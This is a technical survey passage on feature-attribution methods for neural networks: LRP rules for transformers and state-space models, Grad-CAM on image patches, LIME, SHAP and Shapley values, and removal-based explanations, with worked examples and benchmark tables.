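They also used the method to outline objects that DETR, an encoder-decoder network, had detected in 5,000 photographs. Their maps reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the best alternative and 0.1 for rollout. This evidence is weaker because a map that covers a whole object scores well even if the network relied on only part of it. They had to lower the required overlap with the true outline from 0.5 to 0.2.

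"Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers" (Chefer et al., 2021) tested its method on ViT, an image classifier that uses only self-attention. The results were nearly the same as those of the group's earlier method, which combined attention with LRP, and the paper concluded that LRP was unnecessary. Later work disputes this, partly because a method that drops negative values can't show evidence against a class.

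### Conservative propagation and AttnLRP

LRP researchers usually ask for a stricter form of completeness called conservation, in which every layer passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives. Ali and colleagues restore it by treating the attention weights pᵢⱼ and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants. The ordinary LRP rule then applies to attention, with pᵢⱼ in place of the fixed weights wᵢⱼ. To implement this, a programmer only has to block gradients through these quantities and then run Gradient × Input.

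Ali and colleagues tested the two rules separately and together on nine tasks involving text, digits and molecules. For text, they started with placeholders only, restored the words in order of relevance and tracked the probability of the correct class. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.554 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.652 |
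| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule, so normalisation seems to have distorted the heat maps more than the products in attention did. The attention rule mattered more in another test, which removed the least relevant words first and measured the error in the output. On the film-review sentences, adding the attention rule to the normalisation rule lowered this error from 1.78 to 1.56.

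When attention weights are treated as constants, a word that directs attention to another word but supplies no content itself gets no credit. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) instead split each product equally between the attention weight and the value, a rule they derive from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. In the example, this is the repair that gives (3, 3), whereas Ali and colleagues' rule gives (0, 6).

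The half that goes to the attention weight must then pass through softmax. For a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ·(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ·Σⱼ Rⱼ′),

where R′ is the relevance arriving at the outputs. With inputs (1, 0), the outputs are about (0.73, 0.27). If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first output, the first input gets 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 and the second gets nothing. The missing 0.73 goes to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias by noting that softmax with N inputs returns 1/N even when all of them are zero, so part of its output can't come from the inputs. For normalisation, they arrive at essentially the same treatment as Ali and colleagues.

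Faithfulness was measured by removing tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and taking the area between the two curves. Random attributions score about zero. For the question-answering model Mixtral, the evaluation measured how often the highest-rated token was in the correct answer.

| Method | ViT, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers |
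|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP scores highest in every column, but its large margin on ViT comes mostly from the γ rule rather than from how it handles attention. For that network, Achtibat and colleagues also applied this rule, which favours positive contributions and reduces noise, in the linear layers. When they added it to Ali and colleagues' method, that method's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, only 0.13 below AttnLRP's.

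The gap on Mixtral is harder to dismiss. Mixtral uses a softmax to choose between groups of neurons called experts, and it multiplies signals together outside attention. Ali and colleagues' method did worse there than plain Gradient × Input. However, AtMan scored 0.83 to AttnLRP's 0.72 on the overlap between the highlighted tokens and the correct answer.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested individual neurons by changing them. In the language model Phi-1.5, they used AttnLRP to find a neuron that helped the model produce "Arctic" in a sentence about where ice bears live. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron linked to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This is one hand-picked example, but it tests an effect inside the network without removing any of the input.

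AttnLRP still largely fits the modified chain rule. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a closely related version by multiplying the input by a gradient with altered local slopes. These changes now apply to products and normalisation as well as to single-input nonlinearities.

### Grad-CAM on image patches

Grad-CAM adds up weighted feature maps, so their cells must correspond to places in the image. Otherwise, the summed values could not be drawn as a heat map over the image.

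A vision transformer keeps its patches in a list, but their order is known, so they can be put back into a grid. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid. The greater difficulty is that many vision transformers classify from an extra "class token", which gathers information from the patches. In the final layer's output, the score depends only on this token, so the gradients for the patches are all zero and Grad-CAM produces a blank heat map.

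Chefer and colleagues therefore use a version of Grad-CAM that works on the last attention layer. It treats each head's attention from the class token to the patches as a feature map and weights the maps using gradients. This version did poorly on ViT. When they removed the most relevant patches first, the area under the accuracy curve was 34.06 for Grad-CAM, 20.05 for rollout and 17.32 for their own method (lower is better). A single attention layer may contain too little of the calculation. *GMAR* (2025) instead weights the heads using gradients and then rolls the attention out through all layers.

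In Achtibat and colleagues' tests, the adapted Grad-CAM scored only 0.27 on ViT but found the correct answer 82% of the time on Mixtral. The method may do better when the evidence is in one short passage.

### State-space models

A state-space model reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory h:

hₜ = Aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ·xₜ, and yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ.

A controls how much of its memory the layer keeps, B how much of the new token it adds, and C what it reads out. In the Mamba architecture, all three depend on the input, so the model can keep different information for different inputs. According to *Mamba* (2023), this selection lets the model respond to context while its computation grows only in proportion to sequence length.

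Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started with Gradient × Input and looked for the steps that break conservation. They found three and repaired each of them:

1. Mamba's activation function, SiLU, multiplies x by the sigmoid σ(x). They treat σ(x) as a constant. At x = 1, this removes an excess of about 27%.
2. The memory update multiplies signals by A, B and C. They treat all three as constants.
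3. A gate multiplies the layer's output by another signal computed from the same input, which doubles the relevance. They split the relevance equally between the two.

MambaLRP uses both repairs for products within one network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two on the gate, again using the area between two removal curves. On ImageNet photographs, splitting relevance equally scored 4.715 and treating the gate as a constant scored 3.592. On film reviews, the scores were 1.978 and 1.577. They did not try treating the other factor as a constant, because that would cut off the branch that carries information over long distances.

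Removing the rule for the memory update lowered the ImageNet score the most, to 0.144, compared with 4.022 without the gate rule and 4.618 without the SiLU rule. The best competing method, an adaptation of gradient-weighted rollout, scored 2.676, and Gradient × Input scored −0.018, no better than random. In one photograph, MambaLRP's map showed that the network was relying on a Chinese watermark.

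### One rule for every architecture

Chefer and colleagues present their method as applicable to any transformer, and *LibraGrad* (2024) claims "universally better" attributions for vision transformers by balancing the flow of gradients. Its correction also works with several existing methods, though how much it helps depends on the method. On MLP-Mixer, an image network with no attention, it raised Gradient × Input from 61.8 to 79.3 on an accuracy-based removal score, where random attributions get about 50. Attention is therefore not the only source of distorted gradients. The same correction raised HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, only from 56.1 to 56.7.

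*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) generalizes LRP differently, by attaching rules to basic operations instead of whole layers. The program works backwards through the graph of operations that the software records for computing gradients, handling each operation only after all the relevance from later operations has arrived. This could spare researchers from writing new code for every architecture, but someone still has to choose a rule for multiplication.

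Even when relevance is split equally among multiplied factors, the attributions can depend on the order of multiplication. For a product of N factors, Achtibat and colleagues give each factor 1/N of the relevance, so each factor in 2·3·4 = 24 receives 8. If the program instead multiplies two numbers at a time and splits relevance equally at each step, computing 2·3 first gives the factors 6, 6 and 12, while computing 3·4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in all three cases, and relevance is conserved in each.

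The best setting also varies between networks, as results with the γ rule show. The rule more than doubled the score of Ali and colleagues' method on ViT. Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise in language models, so they left the rule out for those models. In a vision version of Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that using the rule in all linear and convolutional layers lowered the score from 4.684 to 4.196. Using it only in the convolutional layers raised the score slightly, to 4.715.

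Two recent papers also question what LRP should measure in a transformer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with occlusion of one token at a time. The two methods will inevitably disagree somewhat, because occlusion counts joint effects twice, while a rule that conserves relevance counts them once. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing rules miss the contribution of a token's position, which transformers represent separately from its content.

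Models that combine text, images and other data make a common standard harder to establish. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for such models, lists evaluation datasets that range from film reviews and bird photographs to computer code. Results on such different material are hard to compare.

The evidence supports a general procedure of finding the operations that distort relevance and repairing each one, but it does not support one set of repairs for every network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* likewise matches the method to the network, applying rollout to ViT but not to Swin, a transformer that attends within small windows and progressively merges patches. Sarpong and Commey include the conservation rule among the choices that a study should report. For a transformer or a state-space model, that means stating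 the rule for every product, softmax and normalisation step, because "LRP" alone no longer identifies the method.

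## SHAP: surrogate models and Shapley values

Using propagation rules requires access to a network's layers and a choice of rule for every product and normalisation step. Another family of methods treats the network as a black box. They run it on many altered copies of the input, each with some parts hidden, and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the attributions.

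*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses surrogates to connect the two families. Its framework, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), expresses six existing methods as one linear formula and uses a result from game theory to choose the coefficients.

### LIME

The best-known surrogate method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier. For a photograph, it has four steps:

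1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make copies of the image with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the network on each copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the list of visible superpixels, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

As a formula, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

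Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z is a list of ones and zeros that marks each part as visible or hidden, and f(z) is the network's output for that copy. D is the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω limits the surrogate's complexity, usually by allowing only a few non-zero coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that was 94% accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The highlighted words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

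A surrogate can only describe the effects of including or hiding the parts an image is divided into. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", hiding superpixels will not reveal why, because every patch is sepia. The division into parts is therefore a setting of the method, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares several ways to divide images of documents.

The running function, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2², has two regions and so only four possible copies. The output is 5 with both regions visible, 3 with only region 1, and 0 for the other two. Suppose LIME uses each copy once and halves the weight for every hidden region. The best fit is

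g(z) = −0.89 + 4.33·z1 + 1.33·z2.

At the original input, g gives 4.78 instead of 5. The coefficients also depend on σ. They are (4, 1) if the weight does not fall at all, and they approach occlusion's (5, 2) if it falls very steeply. Ribeiro and colleagues give no rule for choosing σ.

### One form for six methods

Lundberg and Lee define an additive surrogate as any model of the form

g(z) = φ0 + Σ φi·zi,

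where zi is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent. The attributions are the coefficients φi. The six methods differ in what they mean by absence and in how they find the coefficients.

| Method | Meaning of zi = 0 | Source of φi |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | The superpixel turns grey | Weighted linear fit |
| DeepLIFT | The part takes its baseline value | Propagation rule |
| LRP | The part takes the value 0 | Propagation rule |
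| Shapley regression values | Someone retrains the model without the part | Average over all subsets of parts |
| Shapley sampling values | The part varies over values from the training data | Average over sampled subsets |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Nearly the same as Shapley sampling | Average over sampled subsets |

Any method that gives each part one number fits this form after adding a constant. LRP and DeepLIFT therefore fit it, even though neither evaluates the network on copies of the input with parts hidden. For the tiny network in the section on the chain rule, DeepLIFT's attributions of (4, 2) correspond to the surrogate 4·z1 + 2·z2. The surrogate matches the network at the input, where both equal 6, and at the baseline, where both equal 0, but with only the first input present, the surrogate gives 4 and the network gives 3. The form becomes useful only with further conditions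 on the coefficients.

### The Shapley value

The last three methods in the table use the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the payoff by joining. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

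For attributions, the parts of the input are the players. A value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. With n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φi = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·(v(S with i) − v(S)),

summed over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

For the running function with a black baseline, there are two orders:

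| Order | Region 1 adds | Region 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1, then region 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Region 2, then region 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 |

The Shapley values are 4 for region 1 and 1 for region 2, which add up to 5. Region 1 gets the 3 it produces alone plus half of the joint effect of 2, and region 2 gets the other half.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four axioms at once:

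- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total, which for attributions is completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two players who always add the same amount get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if a game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two.

### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee use a different set of conditions, which they state for surrogates:

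- **Local accuracy:** the surrogate matches the model at the original input, so φ0 + Σ φi = f(x) when every part is present.
- **Missingness:** a part that is already absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that part i adds at least as much as before to every set of other parts, the attribution of i does not fall.

Their theorem states that only one additive surrogate meets all three conditions, and its coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME's fit above fails local accuracy because it gives 4.78 instead of 5. DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy on the tiny network, but its attributions of (4, 2) differ from the Shapley values of (4.5, 1.5), so it must break one of the other conditions somewhere.

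*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows with a counterexample that the theorem contains an error. Lundberg and Lee had built on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young and dropped one of its conditions, symmetry, as redundant. Symmetry is needed, however, because a method that always adds the parts in the same fixed order also satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. For the running function, adding region 1 first gives (3, 2). For the product of three inputs that all equal 1, a fixed order gives (0, 0, 1), although the inputs play identical roles. Restoring symmetry excludes these methods and repairs the theorem.

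Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as the Shapley value does. They told 52 participants about three men who won $5 because the best of them had answered five questions correctly. The second man had answered four and the third none. The Shapley value divides the money into $3, $2 and $0. In this and a similar test with 30 participants, people's most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This supports the Shapley value as a way to divide credit fairly, but it is weak evidence about heat maps because the participants already knew how these very small models worked.

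### The Shapley kernel

LIME and the Shapley value seem to have little in common, since one fits a line and the other averages over orders. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if one removes the complexity penalty and changes the weights to

π(z) = (M − 1) / (C(M, k)·k·(M − k)).

M is the number of parts, k is how many of them are visible, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from M. This weighting is the Shapley kernel. With four parts, a copy with one or three visible has a weight of 0.25, and a copy with two visible has a weight of 0.125. LIME gives little weight to copies that are mostly hidden, whereas the Shapley kernel gives an almost empty copy as much weight as an almost complete one.

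When k is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must then match the network exactly on the empty and the complete image. For the running function, this fixes φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 5. The two remaining copies have equal weights, so the problem is to minimise

(φ1 − 3)² + φ2², subject to φ1 + φ2 = 5.

Replacing φ2 with 5 − φ1 gives (φ1 − 3)² + (5 − φ1)², which is smallest at φ1 = 4, halfway between 3 and 5. The solution is (4, 1), the same as the average over orders. The surrogate overestimates the model's output by 1 for each single-region image.

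In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) credit this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge in a footnote that they found this earlier work while writing their own paper.

### The cost of exact values, and two approximations

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for every set of parts, which means 2ⁿ runs for n parts. Sixteen parts require 65,536 runs. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default as 50 superpixels, which would require about 10¹⁵ runs. At a thousand images a second, that would take more than 35,000 years.

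**KernelSHAP** runs the network on only a sample of the possible copies and fits the surrogate to these using the Shapley kernel. For images, the parts are usually superpixels, as in LIME. Lundberg and Lee compared it with Shapley sampling on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of 100. KernelSHAP reached the same accuracy with fewer runs because every run helps estimate all the coefficients at once. LIME's estimates could differ substantially from the Shapley values.

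**DeepSHAP** avoids hidden copies by using the structure of the network. It computes Shapley values for each component, such as one activation function or one max-pooling step, and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. This is fast, but the result is generally not the Shapley value of the whole network. In the tiny network, the ReLU has a single input, which gets all the credit for the change in the ReLU's output. DeepSHAP therefore gives (4, 2), as DeepLIFT does, while the exact Shapley values are (4.5, 1.5).

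Sundararajan and Najmi point out that DeepSHAP's results also depend on how the network computes its function. The attributions for a product of three inputs change with the order of multiplication, as they do with AttnLRP's equal split. DeepSHAP thus lacks implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions.

Lundberg and Lee tested the methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They used each method to choose 20% of an image's pixels to mask, aiming to turn an 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the network's output over 20 images. The output changed more with the methods closer to Shapley values. However, DeepLIFT explained the layer before softmax, while SHAP and LIME explained the final output, which may account for part of the difference.

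### Better estimates since 2025

Many recent estimators get more information from each run by using paired sampling, which runs every copy together with its complement, the copy that shows exactly the parts the first one hides. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why this helps by proving that the Shapley value depends only on the difference between the two outputs in each pair. In the running function, region 1 alone gives 3 and region 2 alone gives 0. If these outputs were 4 and 1, their difference would still be 3 and the Shapley value would still be (4, 1).

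Their estimator, OddSHAP, models only this difference and includes the most important joint effects of several parts. They compared it with other estimators on 30 predictions per task, using about 100 runs per part. The table gives the mean squared error, in units of 10⁻⁵, for an image transformer with 16 patches and a decision-tree model with 30 inputs:

| Estimator | Approach | Image transformer | Tree model |
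|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Averages over random orders | 12 | 11 |
| LeverageSHAP | Improves KernelSHAP's choice of copies | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| RegressionMSR | Fits decision trees, then corrects their error | 1.0 | 30 |
| OddSHAP | Models differences between complements | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| FFD-RD | Ignores joint effects of five or more parts | 53 | 0.064 |

FFD-RD is the most accurate estimator for the tree model and the least accurate for the transformer. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this difference to joint effects of five or more parts, which are negligible in tree models but strong in deep networks. An estimator's accuracy on tabular data therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on images.

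All of these methods fix how they sample before computing any outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the outputs so far to choose the next pair of copies, the one expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. An earlier adaptive method could take hours or days to make its choices, and ShapleyOG cuts that time by a factor of up to 1,634. On average, it is more accurate than the non-adaptive methods for the same total time when each run takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough.

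A sampled estimate has no guaranteed limit on its error. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes upper and lower limits that provably contain the exact value. It divides the sets of parts into groups, bounds what part i can add within each group, and splits groups until the limits are close enough. In the running example, region 1 adds between 3 and 5, so its Shapley value lies in that range. Splitting the sets by whether region 2 is visible gives two groups of equal weight, in which region 1 adds exactly 3 and exactly 5, so both limits become the average, 4. The method handles much larger problems than earlier exact methods, but its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of parts.

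### Many Shapley values

The main objection to SHAP remains even with better estimators. Lundberg and Lee state that the uniqueness theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", so someone must first decide what the model outputs when parts of the input are absent. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that researchers have made this decision in so many ways, with such different results, that the theorem loses its meaning.

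The running function shows how much depends on it. Suppose that both regions are visible in half of the training images and black in the other half. The network and the input stay the same, and only the value function changes:

| Output when some regions are hidden | Region 1 | Region 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden regions turn black | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Hidden regions turn mid-grey (0.5) | 2.125 | 1.125 | 3.25 |
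| Average, with hidden regions copied from random training images | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average over training images that match the visible regions | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Each row is the unique Shapley value for its value function. In the last row, the regions have equal values because they always appear together in the training data, so seeing either one is enough to predict an output of 5. This row's value function is the conditional expectation, which Lundberg and Lee use to define SHAP. To compute it, they assume that the parts are independent, which gives the third row. If they also assume that the model is linear, they can use a single fixed baseline. As Sarpong and Commey note, the third and fourth definitions agree only when the parts are independent, and neighbouring regions of a photograph are rarely independent.

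Conditional expectations can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only 3 of its 10 inputs, but the conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other 7. They prefer a fixed baseline and prove that the resulting Shapley value is the only method that meets a list of conditions on the model itself, including symmetry and a form of monotonicity. Another possible condition is proportionality, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. If proportionality replaces monotonicity in the list, the only method that meets the conditions is Integrated Gradients, which gives (3.67, 1.33) for the running function.

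In reply to critics, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right value function depends on the application. Someone who wants to know what the model computes should replace hidden parts independently of the visible ones. Someone who wants to learn about relationships in the data may prefer the conditional version, which shares credit among correlated inputs. A fixed baseline still gives no credit to any part that equals it, such as average height in an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022).

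Most of the objection stands after this reply, because the reply leaves the choice of value function to the user. But Sundararajan and Najmi go too far in calling the uniqueness result "meaningless". Once the user has chosen black to represent absence, the repaired theorem rules out every additive surrogate except the one with coefficients (4, 1).

For heat maps, the first aim usually seems right. If a watermark appears on every training photograph of a horse, the conditional version can highlight the watermark even when the network ignores it. But replacing regions independently creates images unlike any the network has seen, and the Shapley value then averages over the network's responses to them.

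## Explanation by removing parts of the input

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all compare a network's output with and without certain parts of the input. John Stuart Mill described the same way of looking for causes in the nineteenth century and called it the method of difference. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, use this shared principle to place 26 methods in one framework, in which three choices define a method:

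1. how it removes parts of the input,
2. which behaviour of the model it examines,
3. how it summarises the results for each part.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed value (zero) | Prediction | Change when one part is missing |
| RISE | Fixed value (zero) | Prediction | Average output when the part is visible |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blur | Prediction | Small region whose removal lowers the score |
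| LIME (images) | Fixed value (often grey) | Prediction | Coefficients of a linear surrogate |
| SHAP | Values drawn from the data | Prediction | Shapley values |
| Permutation tests | Values drawn from the data | Error over a whole dataset | Change when one part is missing |

The framework allows any way of removing parts of the input to be combined with any model behaviour to be explained and any way of summarising the results. For example, occlusion, RISE and LIME differ only in how they summarise the results if they all replace the removed parts with the same fixed value. The framework excludes methods that rely on gradients or propagation rules, such as Grad-CAM and LRP, because they don't remove any part of the input.

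### Behaviours and summaries

Most of these methods examine the prediction. Others examine the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. The two approaches can give opposite results when the network makes a mistake. If a shadow leads the network to call a dog a wolf, the shadow raises the score for "wolf" but makes the prediction worse.

Permutation tests shuffle the values of one part of the input among the examples in a dataset and measure how much the average loss grows. This shows how much the model relies on that part in general, so it can't serve as a heat map of one prediction.

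The summary has to condense a very large number of outputs, one for every set of visible parts. RISE, a method from 2018, shows each part with a probability of one half and averages the output over the copies in which part i is visible:

attribution of part i = average of v(S) over the sets S that contain i,

where v(S) is the output with only the parts in S visible. For the running function, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2² at (1, 1) with a black baseline, the summaries give:

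| Summary | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the region from the full image (occlusion) | 5 | 2 |
| Add the region to an empty image | 3 | 0 |
| Average output when the region is visible (RISE) | 4 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 1 |

RISE gives region 2 an attribution of 2.5, the average of the output when region 2 is shown alone (0) and with region 1 (5). This includes output that region 1 produces by itself. Even a region that the model ignores would get the average output over all copies. Subtracting the average over the copies that hide the region, 1.5 for region 2, leaves the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. RISE's attribution equals the average output over all copies plus half the Banzhaf value, so a RISE map ranks the regions as the Banzhaf value does, but its numbers don't measure their contributions.

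The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same for two parts but usually differ for more, and the Banzhaf value then lacks completeness. For a product of three inputs that all equal 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

Meaningful Perturbations selects a region instead of scoring every part. It looks for the set of parts R that minimises

v(all parts except R) + λ·(number of parts in R),

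where λ is the price of removing one part. Suppose that λ = 1 and removed regions turn black in the running function. Removing nothing costs 5, removing region 2 costs 3 + 1 = 4, removing both costs 0 + 2 = 2, and removing region 1 costs 0 + 1 = 1, so the method selects region 1.

A photograph has too many possible regions to try them all, so the method gives each pixel a removal strength between 0 and 1 and adjusts these strengths step by step. An unrestricted search might find a scattered pattern of pixels that only fools the network. To prevent this, the method uses a coarse mask, penalises rough edges and shifts the image randomly during the search.

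LIME's weighted fit gives Shapley values when the weights come from the Shapley kernel, and other weights can reproduce other summaries. Covert and colleagues prove that, without a penalty on complexity, the fit gives occlusion's attributions if only the full image and the copies with one part hidden have nonzero weight. It gives Banzhaf values if all copies have equal weight.

### Ways to remove a part

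A network usually needs a value for every pixel, so a method must put something in place of the hidden ones. The choice determines the value function:

| Removal | Output when only some parts are visible |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f with hidden parts at their baseline values |
| Blur | f with hidden parts blurred |
| Independent draws | Average of f with hidden parts copied from random training images |
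| Conditional draws | Average of f with hidden parts drawn to fit the visible ones |
| Generated infill | f with hidden parts painted in by a generative model |

Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

A fixed baseline is fast, but a black one gives no credit to black pixels, including the empty space at the top of a 4 that distinguishes it from a 9. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, also question the idea that black is neutral because its value is close to zero. Black is still an arbitrary choice when the network has biases or when only part of the image turns black.

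Blur removes fine detail but leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable, so Covert and colleagues do not count it as full removal. Their definition requires that the contents of the hidden parts have no effect on the output, but a blurred region still depends on the original pixels.

Independent draws meet this requirement, but they can combine parts that do not belong together, such as a dog's head and a piece of sky. Conditional draws keep the image coherent, so if someone hides the middle of a zebra, the replacement should usually contain stripes.

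Computing the conditional average exactly would require the probability of every possible completion of an image. A generative model can approximate the average by filling in the hidden region, as in FIDO-CA, which often needs only one sample. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* added this kind of infill to occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbations, and Covert and colleagues report that it improved the methods' performance on many metrics.

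### Two regions that always match

A small example separates independent from conditional removal. Two regions of an image always have the same value, either 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model uses only region 1, so f = x1. At the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Removal | Neither visible | Region 1 visible | Region 2 visible | Both visible | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
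| Black baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Independent draws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional draws | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

With independent draws, region 2 never changes the average output, so region 1 gets all the credit. With conditional draws, if region 2 equals 1, so does region 1. Whichever region comes first raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of 0.25.

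Independent removal shows which regions the model uses, while conditional removal shows how much each region reveals about the model's output. Someone checking whether a postcode could reveal a protected attribute such as race may prefer conditional removal, because the postcode can carry this information even if the model never uses the attribute itself.

The removal choice also affects which summaries work. If occlusion uses conditional draws here, it gives (0, 0), because either region alone can recover the output. A heat map would then mark neither region as important, although the image as a whole raised the output from 0.5 to 1.

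### The link to information theory

Covert and colleagues prefer conditional removal because, as they prove, only conditional draws make the model's probabilities for full and partial images consistent with one another and with the distribution of the data. This result applies when the model outputs the probability of a class and its output for a partial image should also be a valid probability given the visible parts.

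The example shows how independent draws can fail this test. When only region 2 is visible and equals 1, they give an output of 0.5, but the output should be 1 because region 1 always equals 1 in such images. A fixed baseline is consistent only with an imaginary dataset in which every part always has its baseline value.

If the model's probabilities are also correct, the explanation measures information. The logarithm of the probability given to the correct class y then equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information between y and the visible parts x_S:

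I(y; x_S) = log₂[p(y | x_S) / p(y)].

This number measures how much less surprising the class becomes once the visible parts are known. In the example, if y is the class "region 1 equals 1", seeing either region raises its probability from 0.5 to 1, which is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Seeing both also gives 1 bit, because the second region adds no information. The average of this number over a dataset is the mutual information between the parts and the class.

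No trained network gives exactly correct probabilities, so these quantities are approximations. The argument also holds only if the output for a partial image should be a prediction based on what is visible. Covert and colleagues accept that other kinds of removal may suit users who only want to trace the model's calculation.

### Experiments with 80 combinations

Covert and colleagues combined different ways of removing parts of the input and summarizing the effects into 80 methods, 68 of them new, and tested them on three datasets. To approximate conditional draws, they trained a second network to match the original model's predictions when random parts were missing. They call this network a surrogate, but "mask-trained copy" is a clearer name here because, unlike LIME's linear surrogate, it is a full network that works for any input.

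The first dataset contains 12 facts about each person in a census, and a tree-based model predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. With so few inputs, Covert and colleagues could train a separate model for every set of visible inputs and use these as the reference for conditional removal. Across 256 people, the mask-trained copy came closest to the reference on average, although it occasionally made large errors. Fixed values and uniformly random values usually gave very different attributions. RISE's summary differed noticeably from all the others, as expected, because it does not measure contributions.

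The second dataset was MNIST, the handwritten digits, with a 14-layer convolutional network. This time the methods explained the loss. Covert and colleagues removed pixels from 100 digits, starting with the most important according to each method, and measured the average loss. A higher loss means that the method found pixels the model needed. They repeated the test with three ways of handling the removed pixels. All the methods in this table use Shapley values:

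| Removal used in the explanation | Test with black pixels | Test with the mask-trained copy | Test with a new model trained on incomplete digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Independent draws | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Mask-trained copy | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

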